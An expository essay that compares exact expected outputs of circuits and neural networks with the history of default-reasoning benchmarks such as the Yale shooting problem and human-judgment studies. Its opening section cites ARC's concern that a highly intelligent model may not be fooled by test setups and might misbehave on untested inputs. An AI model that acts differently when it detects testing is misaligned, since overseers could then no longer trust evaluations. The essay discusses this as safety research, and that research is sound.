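# Exact expected outputs as the standard for judging heuristic explanations of neural networks

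## Estimating what a fixed computation does on average

A program that uses no randomness returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. That holds for a logic circuit or a polynomial, and also for a neural network once training has stopped and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. All of these are *fixed computations*, meaning fully specified functions. Anyone who wants to know how such a function behaves in general, and not just on one input, has to settle which inputs count and how often each of them turns up. This is the *input distribution*. The function and the distribution together determine a single number, the *expected output*, which is the average of all the outputs with each input x weighted by its probability p(x):

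E[C(x)] = Σ p(x) · C(x)

If the function only ever returns 0 or 1, its expected output is the probability of getting a 1.

Only the inputs are random here. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) stress that they fix the weights of one particular network and average over its inputs, whereas much of deep learning theory averages over the weights. Averaging over weights describes a typical network of some family, which may behave quite differently from the one being studied.

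A fixed computation has an exact expected output over a given distribution of inputs, even when nobody can compute it. A function of three bits has eight possible inputs, so eight runs are enough to find the exact value, but a function of a hundred bits has about 10^30. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the example of a language model that receives randomly generated mathematics problems. The model's success rate is an expected output that people can measure by running the model and counting correct answers, but cannot yet derive from how the model works.

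Christiano directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wants to derive expected outputs from a model's weights for safety reasons. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) combines an AI model with a "catastrophe detector", a second program that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The expected output of the combined program is the probability that the model does something catastrophic. Finding that probability through test runs is slow when catastrophes are rare. When ARC announced a 2026 estimation contest, it added that a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by the situations its testers set up. ARC would therefore like to learn how often a model would behave badly without relying on tests, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

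### Arguments that fall short of proof

A proof could establish what a network does on average, but ARC considers tight proofs about interesting behaviour in large networks out of reach. Mathematicians often make estimates without a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number below some large N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. Working out exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime is extraordinarily hard, so mathematicians usually treat the two events as independent and multiply 1/ln N by itself, which predicts about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N.

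The rule behind the guess is the *presumption of independence*: if one knows of nothing that links two quantities X and Y, estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. The mathematician Terence Tao had already stated it in essentially this form, as Christiano and colleagues point out. It holds only until somebody finds a link. An odd prime x makes x + 2 odd as well, and therefore twice as likely to be prime; with all known corrections of this kind the estimate rises by about 30%. Applied to x and x + 1, the rule would predict just as many pairs, and there it fails completely, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. (The only such pair is 2 and 3.)

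A *heuristic argument*, written π, is a formal piece of reasoning or advice that supports an estimate without proving it. A *heuristic estimator*, written G, is an algorithm that takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ and returns a best guess, G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). It is similar to a proof checker, which needs one valid proof or disproof to return a verdict. But a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and it must be able to combine several arguments, since any of them may undercut another.

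ARC illustrates the intended behaviour by estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the sensible guess for each of the twenty digits is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the guess for the sum is 90. Calculating √101 shows that its digit is 5, which raises the guess to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which lowers the guess back to 90.

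The true sum is 78, so the first calculation, though correct, moved the estimate half a point further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen even with an ideal estimator, because one part of a sum may by chance be higher than expected when the whole is lower, or the reverse. An argument is therefore not necessarily bad if it worsens the estimate's score.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a general-purpose G should have, but they knew of no algorithm that had them all. The explanation π need not be understandable to people, as long as an algorithm can compute an estimate from it. ARC expects that the explanation of a network may be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible.

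### A circuit with three input bits

The 2022 paper contains a worked example of a boolean circuit small enough to check by hand. A boolean circuit passes bits through a fixed sequence of gates. An AND gate returns 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The following circuit, whose inputs z1, z2 and z3 are fair coin flips, reproduces the example's numbers.

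C = XOR( AND(z1 XOR z3, z1 OR z2), AND(z1 XOR z3, z2 OR z3) )

The output is A XOR B, where A and B are the two AND gates. Both gates receive S = z1 XOR z3 as an input.

The simplest estimate applies the presumption of independence at every gate. Each input bit is 1 with probability 1/2. For a gate whose inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, the rule gives pq for AND, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for OR, and p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for XOR. Working through the circuit:

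- S gets 1/2, and each of the two OR gates gets 3/4.
- A and B each get 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
- The output gets 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

With only eight inputs it is easy to find out whether this is right.

| z1 z2 z3 | S = z1 XOR z3 | z1 OR z2 | z2 OR z3 | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
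| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 on two inputs out of eight. The expected output is 2/8, and the estimate was nearly twice that.

The columns also show that the mistake entered after A and B were estimated. S is 1 in four of the eight rows and each OR gate in six, as estimated. A and B are each 1 in three rows, so both estimates of 3/8 are exact. Multiplying the probabilities works for A because S and z1 OR z2 are independent, even though they share the input z1. Since z3 is a fair coin, S is 1 half of the time whatever z1 and z2 are. The same argument works for B, with z1 in place of z3.

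The whole error therefore arises at the last gate. The probability that exactly one of A and B is 1 equals 3/8 + 3/8 minus twice the probability that both are 1. If A and B were independent, the probability that both are 1 would be 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64, but in the table both are 1 in two rows, which is 16/64. Doubling the difference of 7/64 gives the full gap of 14/64 between the estimate and the true value. Christiano and colleagues trace the correlation to the input S, which the two AND gates share. When S is 0, A and B are both 0, and when S is 1, both have a good chance of being 1. If the two gates had used separate coin flips instead, the estimate of 30/64 would have been exact.

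Suppose we now give the estimator an argument, π₁, consisting of the observation that A and B share S. Half the time, S is 0 and the output is 0. The other half, A equals z1 OR z2, and B equals z2 OR z3. Each of these is 1 with probability 3/4, so if we treat them as independent given S, exactly one of them is 1 with probability 3/8. The new estimate is half of that, or 12/64, which is much closer to 16/64 than before but now too low.

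π₁ leaves out a second link. When S is 1, z1 and z3 differ, so one of them is 1 and the two OR gates cannot both return 0. Each gate returns 0 in a quarter of these cases, so exactly one of them returns 1 in half of these cases. Since S is 1 half the time, both conditions hold in a quarter of all cases. The estimate starts at 30/64, falls to 12/64 with π₁, and reaches the true value of 16/64 when this second link is added as π₂, all without running the circuit on any input.

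Multiplication shows the same mistake more clearly. Let Z be drawn from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and let both inputs of a multiplication gate be Z. Treating the inputs as independent gives 0 × 0 = 0 for the mean of Z², but the true mean is 1. Larger circuits reuse values in many places, and ARC gives this reuse as one typical reason a naive estimate misses the true average by more than chance would explain.

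### Estimating by running the computation

*Monte Carlo sampling* needs none of this reasoning. Draw N inputs at random from the input distribution, run the function on each, and average the outputs. The average will be off by some random amount, whose typical size is the *standard error*:

standard error = σ / √N

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single output. For an output that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, σ = √(p(1 − p)). The three-bit circuit has p = 1/4 and σ of about 0.43, so a hundred runs give a standard error of 0.043 and ten thousand runs give 0.0043. Each further decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many runs.

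A hundred runs are enough to catch the bad estimate of 30/64, which lies about 0.22, or five standard errors, above the truth. Sampling is unnecessary for a circuit with three input bits, because there are only eight inputs to list. But the standard error formula does not include the number of input bits, so a hundred runs would estimate the average of a circuit with a hundred input bits just as precisely, if its outputs vary by the same amount.

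Sampling is therefore the baseline that other methods should beat. Wu and colleagues use N = 1/ε² samples, which gives a mean squared error of order ε². They compare this with cumulant propagation, which carries summary statistics from layer to layer without running the network. ARC conjectures that suitable reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time, a claim it calls the matching sampling principle.

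Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random runs have a 99.9% chance of containing no misbehaviour, in which case the estimate will be zero. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, sampling is essentially useless for probabilities far below 1/N, where N is the number of samples.

On the three-bit circuit, though, sampling does well. A long run of random inputs gives very nearly 1/4, while listing all eight inputs gives exactly 1/4, as does the argument from the shared gate and the two OR gates. All three are more accurate than the gate-by-gate estimate. Christiano and colleagues rank such methods by how well they explain the circuit's behavior rather than by accuracy. They grant that a thousand random runs can be more convincing than a heuristic argument, since no overlooked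 link between gates could upset the result, but they object that the runs do not show why the circuit behaves as it does. Sampling would work equally well on a copy of the circuit that a cryptographer had scrambled beyond recognition. They consider an exhaustive list an explanation, but a bad one, because it replaces one unexplained fact with a separate coincidence for every input. They admit that they cannot define the difference formally.

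Theories of default reasoning, which deal with conclusions that normally hold but that people withdraw on learning of an exception, mostly had to rely on people's sense of what is reasonable. Here, an estimate can be checked against the exact average. The estimate of 30/64 is wrong by 14/64, however reasonable the argument behind it seems. It is much less clear whether such an error, or its absence, is enough to decide which explanation to accept.

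## How theories of commonsense inference were judged

Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will probably assume that Tweety can fly, but will drop the assumption after learning that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because any conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. From the late 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence developed *nonmonotonic* logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. They wanted programs that could act on incomplete information, as people do.

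Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, added *default rules* to ordinary logic; the journal version followed in 1980. The rule for birds is:

Bird(x) : M Flies(x) / Flies(x)

The part before the colon is the prerequisite, M stands for "it is consistent to believe", and the part after the slash is the conclusion. If x is a bird and nothing else we believe rules out that x flies, we may conclude that x flies. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the consistency test fails and the rule no longer applies.

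Rules can also conflict. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, that Republicans normally are not, and that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two *extensions* (sets of beliefs that each satisfy all the rules), one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

Reiter worked out a complete proof theory for a large class of defaults. It determines what follows from such rules, but not whether a sensible person would draw the same conclusions.

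### The Yale shooting problem

By the mid-1980s logicians had studied the technical properties of these logics, while researchers with practical problems used default rules informally and hoped that the technical details would work out. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott tested this by writing a very short story as axioms and examining what followed from them in these logics. They published a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, in 1987.

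In the story, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who is alive at the start. The starting situation is S0, and the situations after loading, waiting and shooting are S1, S2 and S3. Is the person alive in S3?

Classical logic does not assume that things stay as they are. To derive that John is still awake after eating breakfast, one needs an axiom to that effect, and then another for every other fact that breakfast leaves alone. This is the *frame problem*. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a single general axiom in place of all these, under which facts persist unless an event is *abnormal* with respect to them. The shooting story then needs four axioms:

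1. The person is alive in S0.
2. The gun is loaded after any loading.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
4. A fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

In symbols, axiom 4 is

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))

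where T(f, s) means that fact f holds in situation s, AB marks an abnormality, and RESULT(e, s) is the situation after event e.

These axioms alone leave almost everything open, because any event might be abnormal. McCarthy's remedy was *circumscription*, which keeps only the *minimal* models of the axioms. A model is a way the story could go, and it is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities. Some abnormality is unavoidable here. The gun is loaded in S1. If it stays loaded during the wait, the shooting is abnormal by axiom 3; if it does not, the waiting is abnormal by axiom 4. One abnormality is enough in either case, which leaves two minimal models:

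| | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the wait unloads the gun |

The unintended model comes from reasoning backwards from the assumption that the shot was normal, so the person survives it. The gun then cannot have been loaded in S2. Since it was loaded in S1, it must have become unloaded during the wait.

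Each model has a different abnormality, so neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, and circumscription keeps both models. Only what is true in both can then be derived, which means that the person is alive in S2 and either alive or dead in S3. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's logic, where the outcomes appear as two extensions, and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to create.

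The second story violates none of the four axioms. Hanks and McDermott rejected it because it contradicted what they meant by the axioms. They had listed nothing as abnormal about waiting, so they intended that nothing about it would be abnormal. They had picked reasoning about time partly because people have "even stronger intuitions about what inferences should then follow", so anyone could see whether a logic had failed. McCarthy judged circumscription in the same way. In his response, *temporal reasoning and default logic* (1986), he wrote that it did just what it should for Nixon, but that in other cases the current combination of circumscription and axioms "doesn't do what we want". He was not yet sure whether to change circumscription, the axioms or both.

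Many repairs followed. Baker and Ginsberg proposed one in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, although they found it hard to imagine what another could contribute. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. An abnormal wait comes earlier than an abnormal shot, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies. Hanks and McDermott agreed that this gives the intended answer here, but pointed out that the preference for late abnormalities had then become the real theory and needed a justification from outside the logic. They also doubted that it would always be right, because if several years passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

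McDermott soon gave up on the wider programme. The plan to write down commonsense knowledge as axioms depended on the premise that most reasoning is deductive or nearly so, which he attacked in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). Doyle largely agreed in a commentary on the essay, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987). In notes titled *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), McCarthy called some of the difficulties real and others imaginary, and remained optimistic about logic. McDermott thought that researchers should go back to writing programs and treat axioms as data for the programs to use. That would have allowed a different kind of test, such as whether a program that plans a delivery route gets the parcels there.

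### Experts who disagreed

Nobody defended the model in which the gun unloads itself, but researchers agreed less about *inheritance*, the passing of properties from a class to its subclasses and members. *A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987) compared several inheritance systems that all handled the standard examples properly but contradicted one another in other cases.

In their clearest case, Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Elephants are normally gray, but royal elephants are not. The researcher Erik Sandewall considered it obvious that Clyde is not gray. African elephants inherit their grayness only from elephants in general, and the more specific information about royal elephants overrides it. Touretzky's own earlier system treated the case as ambiguous.

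George is a marine and a chaplain. Men normally drink beer, chaplains normally do not, and marines and chaplains are typically men. This network of classes has exactly the same shape as Clyde's, with chaplains in place of royal elephants and marines in place of African elephants, so Sandewall's rule implies that George does not drink beer. Touretzky and colleagues were much less certain, because marines and chaplains are both rather unlike the typical man, in different ways. A system that uses only the network's shape cannot match people's intuitions about both Clyde and George.

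Even two cautious systems can reach different conclusions. Suppose Nixon is also a football fan, and that pacifists are normally anti-military while football fans normally are not. One system draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. That removes the only argument that he is anti-military, so the system concludes that he is not, because he is a football fan. Another system would still allow that he may be a pacifist and therefore anti-military, so it would leave both questions open. Touretzky and colleagues suggested that there might be no single best approach, just as there are alternative logics.

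In 1989, Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems with the answers that researchers in the field generally accepted. Future theories were supposed to reproduce these answers. In the simplest problem, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is not on the table. The accepted answer is that B is on the table, because an exception for one block has no bearing on another. For Republican Quakers, the accepted answer is that no conclusion follows. The list made theories easier to compare, but its answers were still the considered opinions of the people building the theories.

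### Human judgment as the standard

The philosopher Francis Jeffry Pelletier and the computer scientist Renée Elio wanted to replace those opinions with data. In *What should default reasoning be, by default?* (1997), they observed that artificial intelligence researchers justified their interest in default reasoning by pointing to how well people do it, but consulted only their own intuitions about it. Pelletier and Elio argued that default theories are supposed to explain the conclusions people actually draw. They rejected the reply that human performance is irrelevant to a theory of ideal competence. A valid deductive argument is valid even if most people reject it, but Pelletier and Elio saw no such external standard for default reasoning.

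Elio and Pelletier had already started to collect the data. For *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (1993), they gave 80 psychology students everyday versions of Lifschitz's first four problems. In one, electric drills normally belong in the utility cabinet, but a Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the students had to say where the Black & Decker drill is. Each student solved every problem twice, once with extra details that made the two objects resemble each other. The instructions stressed that there were no right or wrong answers.

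The students gave the official answer 58.5% of the time, answered "can't tell" 17.6% of the time, and said that the second object would behave like the exception 10% of the time. The official answer was most common, at 76%, when the two objects had little in common and the problem did not reveal where the exceptional one was. It fell to 45% when the objects were similar and the problem did reveal this. Half of the students answered for a robot instead of for themselves, and this half chose "can't tell" more often than the other half on two of the four problems.

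*On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (Elio and Pelletier, 1996) examined which similarities mattered. Its 69 subjects, in three equal groups, read that medical journals are usually in the health sciences library but that one, Cardiac News, is in a departmental reading room. They then had to say where another journal, Drug Developments, was. Subjects told of no similarity between the journals applied the default 70% of the time. The rate was 54% among those told that both were Canadian and had light-blue covers, and 45% among those told that both were expensive, in daily use and often stolen. Thefts might explain why the library had moved Cardiac News, and the same explanation would then apply to Drug Developments. The official answer doesn't allow for this sensible reasoning, so here the experiment found a real gap in the theories.

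Other results are harder to accept as a standard. In a pilot for the 1993 study, nearly 90% of subjects concluded that birds other than ostriches fly, but only 53% did when the problem also mentioned that bats fly. Elio and Pelletier had no explanation for the difference, and there seems to be no good reason why a fact about bats should affect conclusions about birds. If people's answers define what is correct, this answer is correct too. The effect was also unstable. In the second experiment of the 1996 paper, 64 subjects answered questions of the same form about trees and snakes, and the extra exception lowered the figure only from 72% to 69%. For Republican Quakers, half of the pilot subjects drew a conclusion, and they split evenly between hawk and pacifist.

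Ford (2005), in *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, agreed that human default reasoning deserves study but rejected the idea that it defines correctness. She and Billington had given 19 students problems about invented plants and animals, so that they could not answer from memory. When nothing conflicted with the expected conclusion, all 19 drew it on one problem and 17 did on another. On problems with the structure of the penguin example, in which two defaults conflict, only 7 of 19 drew it, as did 2 of 12 in another study. Ford noted that the penguin example itself is misleading because everyone already knows that penguins do not fly. Hewson and Vogel's follow-up to Elio and Pelletier's pilot, *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning*, had also found little support for the predicted preference for the more specific class.

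Ford learned why from her interviews. Some students counted arguments that did not exist, some preferred whichever side contained the word "all", and some had forgotten one of the premises. Ford reasonably called these mistakes, but to do so she needed a standard other than what most people do.

### Counting as a standard

Ford's standard was based partly on counting. She asked people to suppose that all of Jim's friends are Tom's friends and that Tom's friends are usually Fred's friends, and then asked whether it was possible that none of Jim's friends are Fred's friends. It is possible, because Jim's friends may all be among the friends of Tom's who are not Fred's friends. In the same way, "all penguins are birds" and "birds usually fly" could both be true even if no penguin flies, whereas "penguins usually do not fly" is directly about penguins. The argument that Tweety, a penguin, does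 not fly is therefore stronger than the argument that he does. Ford found that people who understood such questions tended to decide between conflicting defaults by the strength of the arguments, while others answered inconsistently.

The philosopher Ernest Adams had worked out a probabilistic version of this idea much earlier, and Judea Pearl and Hector Geffner applied it to defaults in the 1980s and early 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such systems logics of extreme probabilities. In them, "Birds fly" means that at least a proportion 1 − ε of birds fly, where ε is a small number. A conclusion follows from a set of defaults if we can bring its probability as close to 1 as we like by making ε small enough, whatever else is true of the population.

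The penguin case then needs no special principle about specific classes. Suppose:

P(flies | bird) ≥ 1 − ε

P(does not fly | penguin) ≥ 1 − ε

Every penguin is a bird, so learning that a penguin is also a bird adds nothing:

P(does not fly | penguin and bird) = P(does not fly | penguin) ≥ 1 − ε

Tweety, who is both a bird and a penguin, very probably does not fly. The premises also imply that penguins make up at most ε/(1 − ε) of all birds, because at most a share ε of birds are flightless and at least a share 1 − ε of penguins are. With ε = 0.1, at most one bird in nine is a penguin.

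Anyone who disagrees with this conclusion has made a mistake in arithmetic. Arithmetic is thus an old external standard for at least some default reasoning. Delgrande, in *What's in a Default?*, observed that most research had gone into how to draw inferences from defaults and much less into what a default means. If a default means a proportion, several of the disputed inferences have definite answers.

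Adams's definition can give disappointing answers, however. In one problem that Ford and Billington gave their students, all plants of the species zillo are small, small plants are usually found in deserts, and garffi is a zillo. All 19 students concluded that garffi grows in deserts. This does not follow under Adams's definition, because the zillos may all be exceptions. Pearl and Geffner each added further principles so that a default would still apply when irrelevant information was added. In the zillo case, the natural extra assumption is that, among small plants, being a zillo has nothing to do with growing in a desert. This presumption of independence is much like the one Christiano and colleagues use for circuits. We could test it on a circuit by listing the inputs, but we can't test it on zillos because Ford and Billington made up the species.

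In real populations, the premises may not determine the right answer. Suppose there are 1,000 Quakers, 900 of them pacifists, and 1,000 Republicans, 900 of them not pacifists, and that 50 people belong to both groups. All 50 could be pacifists, or none of them, without changing any of the other figures. Finding the true proportion would require a survey of Republican Quakers. Touretzky and colleagues came close to this point in discussing George. They wrote that the most relevant missing information was the rate of beer drinking among marines, and that if it was high enough, it would be better to assume that George drinks. Even that rate would not settle the question, since the marines who are chaplains may be the ones who abstain, so one would need to count how many marine chaplains drink.

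Some defaults are not claims about majorities. "Birds lay eggs" is acceptable, although males and chicks lay none. Pelletier and Elio had complained that researchers took the meaning of such sentences for granted. Their own data suggest that people answer differently when a problem sounds like a question about numbers. When they mentioned class sizes in problems about cigarette taxes and medieval instruments, the share of subjects who let a subclass inherit its parent's property fell from 69% to 47% on one question. In problems about trees and snakes, it stayed at 72%.

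### The shooting as a computation

A causal model removes the ambiguity from the Yale story. The model can be a program with two variables, alive and loaded. Loading sets loaded to 1, waiting changes nothing, and shooting sets alive to 0 if loaded is 1. If alive starts at 1 and the three steps run in order, the program ends with alive = 0 and never produces the history in which the gun unloads itself.

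We can also include Hanks and McDermott's worry about long waits. Suppose the gun becomes unloaded during the wait with probability q. The person then survives with probability q, so the expected value of alive at the end is q. This probability is close to 0 for a wait of a minute and may be close to 1 for a wait of ten years. Anyone who accepts the program and the value of q has to accept the answer, even if it conflicts with their intuitions about guns.

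The logicians of 1986 wanted to derive from a general principle that waiting does not unload the gun, and the frame problem was the difficulty of finding such a principle. Writing a program would not have given them one. Variables in a program keep their values unless an instruction changes them, so whoever writes it has already assumed that the gun stays loaded. Shoham's logic does produce a unique model for a restricted class of causal theories, but it relies on a built-in preference about time. Intuition still guides the choice of program or preference, but it does not affect the result after that.

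Default reasoning therefore had standards other than what people find reasonable, since proportions and causal models both provide one. But most of the published problems specified neither. Their premises fitted many populations or more than one history, and people chose among them by intuition. A fixed computation with a stated input distribution leaves no such choice.

An estimator that has only some of the relevant arguments is like a person reasoning from incomplete information. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird is right to expect Tweety to fly, even if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. In ARC's sum of digits, too, the first calculation moved the guess away from the truth. Reiter's successors argued about the kind of question this raises, which is whether the new guess was still the right one to make at that point. Knowing the true sum is not enough to settle it.

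## What makes an expected output a correct answer

The twenty digits in ARC's example add up to 78, whatever anyone considers a reasonable guess. The average output of a network is supposed to be a fact of the same kind. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The function is fixed, so every input has exactly one output.
2. The input distribution is fixed, so every input has exactly one probability.
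3. The quantity is fixed: it is the average of the outputs, weighted by those probabilities.
4. Therefore exactly one real number is the correct answer, whatever anyone thinks.

The argument holds whenever there are finitely many inputs and the function returns a number for each, because the average is then a finite sum. The three-bit circuit meets both conditions. In other settings each premise can fail, though there is usually a way to repair it.

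### Averages that do not exist

Suppose the input is an endless sequence of fair coin flips, and the function returns 2^k if the first head comes on flip k. This happens with probability 1/2^k, so each possible k adds 2^k × 1/2^k = 1 to the average. Since k can be any positive integer, the average is infinite, even though almost every input has a finite output. If we stop after n flips and return 0 when all of them are tails, the average is n, so the answer depends on where we stop.

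The ratio of two independent standard normal variables is a worse case because it has no expected value. Its positive outputs contribute infinity to the expectation and its negative outputs contribute minus infinity, so the sum is undefined. Sampling doesn't help, because the average of a million such ratios varies as widely as a single ratio.

Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that an expectation may be infinite or undefined if nothing provably bounds the quantity. They advise readers concerned about this to think only of quantities between 0 and 1, such as the output of a function that returns 0 or 1. The networks that Wu and colleagues study can have outputs of any size, but their average outputs still exist because the outputs grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and very large inputs are extremely rare under a normal distribution.

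### Programs that never stop, and computers that round

A program may also fail to return anything. If it searches for a counterexample to a true conjecture, it will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. An input on which the program never stops has no output to include in the sum. When ARC discusses estimators for arbitrary programs, it forces each program to halt after a million steps. That makes the average well defined, but it also changes the function, and a limit of two million steps might give a different average. Circuits need no limit because they always finish after a fixed number of operations, but a language model that writes until it produces an end marker does. Such a model also usually picks its words at random, so the random draws have to count as part of the input.

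Rounding is a subtler problem. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, because the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes out as 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order on each run, so the same network can return slightly different outputs for the same input. The differences are normally tiny, but if a language model has two nearly tied candidates for the next word, rounding can decide between them, which may change the rest of the text.

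The weights alone therefore don't fully determine the function. One could define the network by exact arithmetic and treat every real run as an approximation, or one could specify the order of all operations. One could also treat the order as another random input and average over it. Each definition gives exactly one average, though the averages may differ slightly between definitions.

### The same function with different inputs

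An AND gate with two inputs is about as fixed as a function can be, yet its expected output can be almost anything:

| How the two input bits are drawn | Expected output of the AND gate |
|---|---|
| Two independent fair coins | 0.25 |
| Two independent coins that give 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.81 |
| One fair coin, copied to both inputs | 0.5 |

In the last row, each input is still a fair coin on its own, and only the link between them has changed. A full input distribution has to include such links. The Nixon problem gave no link between being a Quaker and being a Republican. Two people who answer 0.25 and 0.5 may both be right about the gate but have different input distributions in mind.

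### Getting hold of the number

The premises guarantee that a correct answer exists, but not that anyone knows it. SHA-256 is a widely used circuit that scrambles data into 256 bits. Suppose a function returns 1 if SHA-256 turns a 256-bit input into 256 zeros, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all inputs is a definite number, but nobody knows whether it is zero, because that depends on whether any such input exists. Christiano and colleagues presume independence and put the probability that at least one exists at about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This is a reasonable degree of confidence that the average is above zero, though the average itself is fixed.

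The most direct way to find an expected output is to run the network on every possible input and average the outputs. If inputs are 20 bits long, there are 1,048,576 of them, and a machine that makes a million runs per second finishes in about a second. With 256 bits there are about 10^77 inputs, and even a machine that makes a billion billion runs per second would need more than 10^51 years.

An exact calculation can sometimes skip whole regions of inputs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, computed a network's *violation rate*, the share of permitted inputs on which it breaks a given safety rule. If all permitted inputs are equally likely, this is the expected output of a function that returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Their method uses existing software that can tell whether a region contains any violation. If a region contains both safe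 and unsafe inputs, the method cuts it in half and examines each half, continuing until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, the network broke the rule at 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%. This rate is specific to that step size, and a finer grid might give a slightly different one. Marzari and colleagues found that the method could not handle even moderately large networks.

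Listing the inputs becomes easy again if the input distribution is a dataset. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that one pass through the data then gives the exact average of any function that runs in reasonable time.

A formula can replace the list altogether. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose its input Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Negative values of Z add nothing to the average, so

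E[ReLU(Z)] = 1/(σ√(2π)) · ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/(2σ²)) dz

The derivative of −σ² · e^(−z²/(2σ²)) is z · e^(−z²/(2σ²)), so the integral equals σ², and

E[ReLU(Z)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ

If the input has mean μ instead of 0, the same steps give

μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 1, moving the mean from 0 to 1 raises the expected output from 0.399 to 1.083.

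The formula also covers a whole network with one hidden layer, if the inputs are independent standard normal variables and there are no added constants. Neuron j first forms a weighted sum of the inputs. That sum is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is the length |wⱼ| of the neuron's weight vector. If the output layer multiplies the neuron's result by vⱼ, the expected output of the network is

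Σ vⱼ · |wⱼ| / √(2π)

This is exact even though the neurons share their inputs, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent. It is no longer exact with a second hidden layer, because the neurons there receive sums of ReLU outputs, which are not normally distributed. Wu and colleagues call the exact expected loss of a network "typically intractable" and look for good approximations instead. They liken these to a rapidly converging series for an integral that has no closed form.

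### Why no shortcut works for every function

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that no fast exact method works for all functions. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting how many inputs pass some fast test. The standard example, #3-SAT, is to count the ways of setting a list of variables to true or false that satisfy every clause of a formula, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

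If a function on n bits returns 1 for k inputs and 0 for the rest, its exact average is k/2^n, so knowing the average is equivalent to knowing k. The value of k also shows whether there is any solution, meaning an input for which the function returns 1. A fast method for computing the exact average of every circuit would therefore prove P = NP, which means that solutions that are fast to check are always fast to find. Most researchers doubt that P = NP. Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the question was still open in November 2026.

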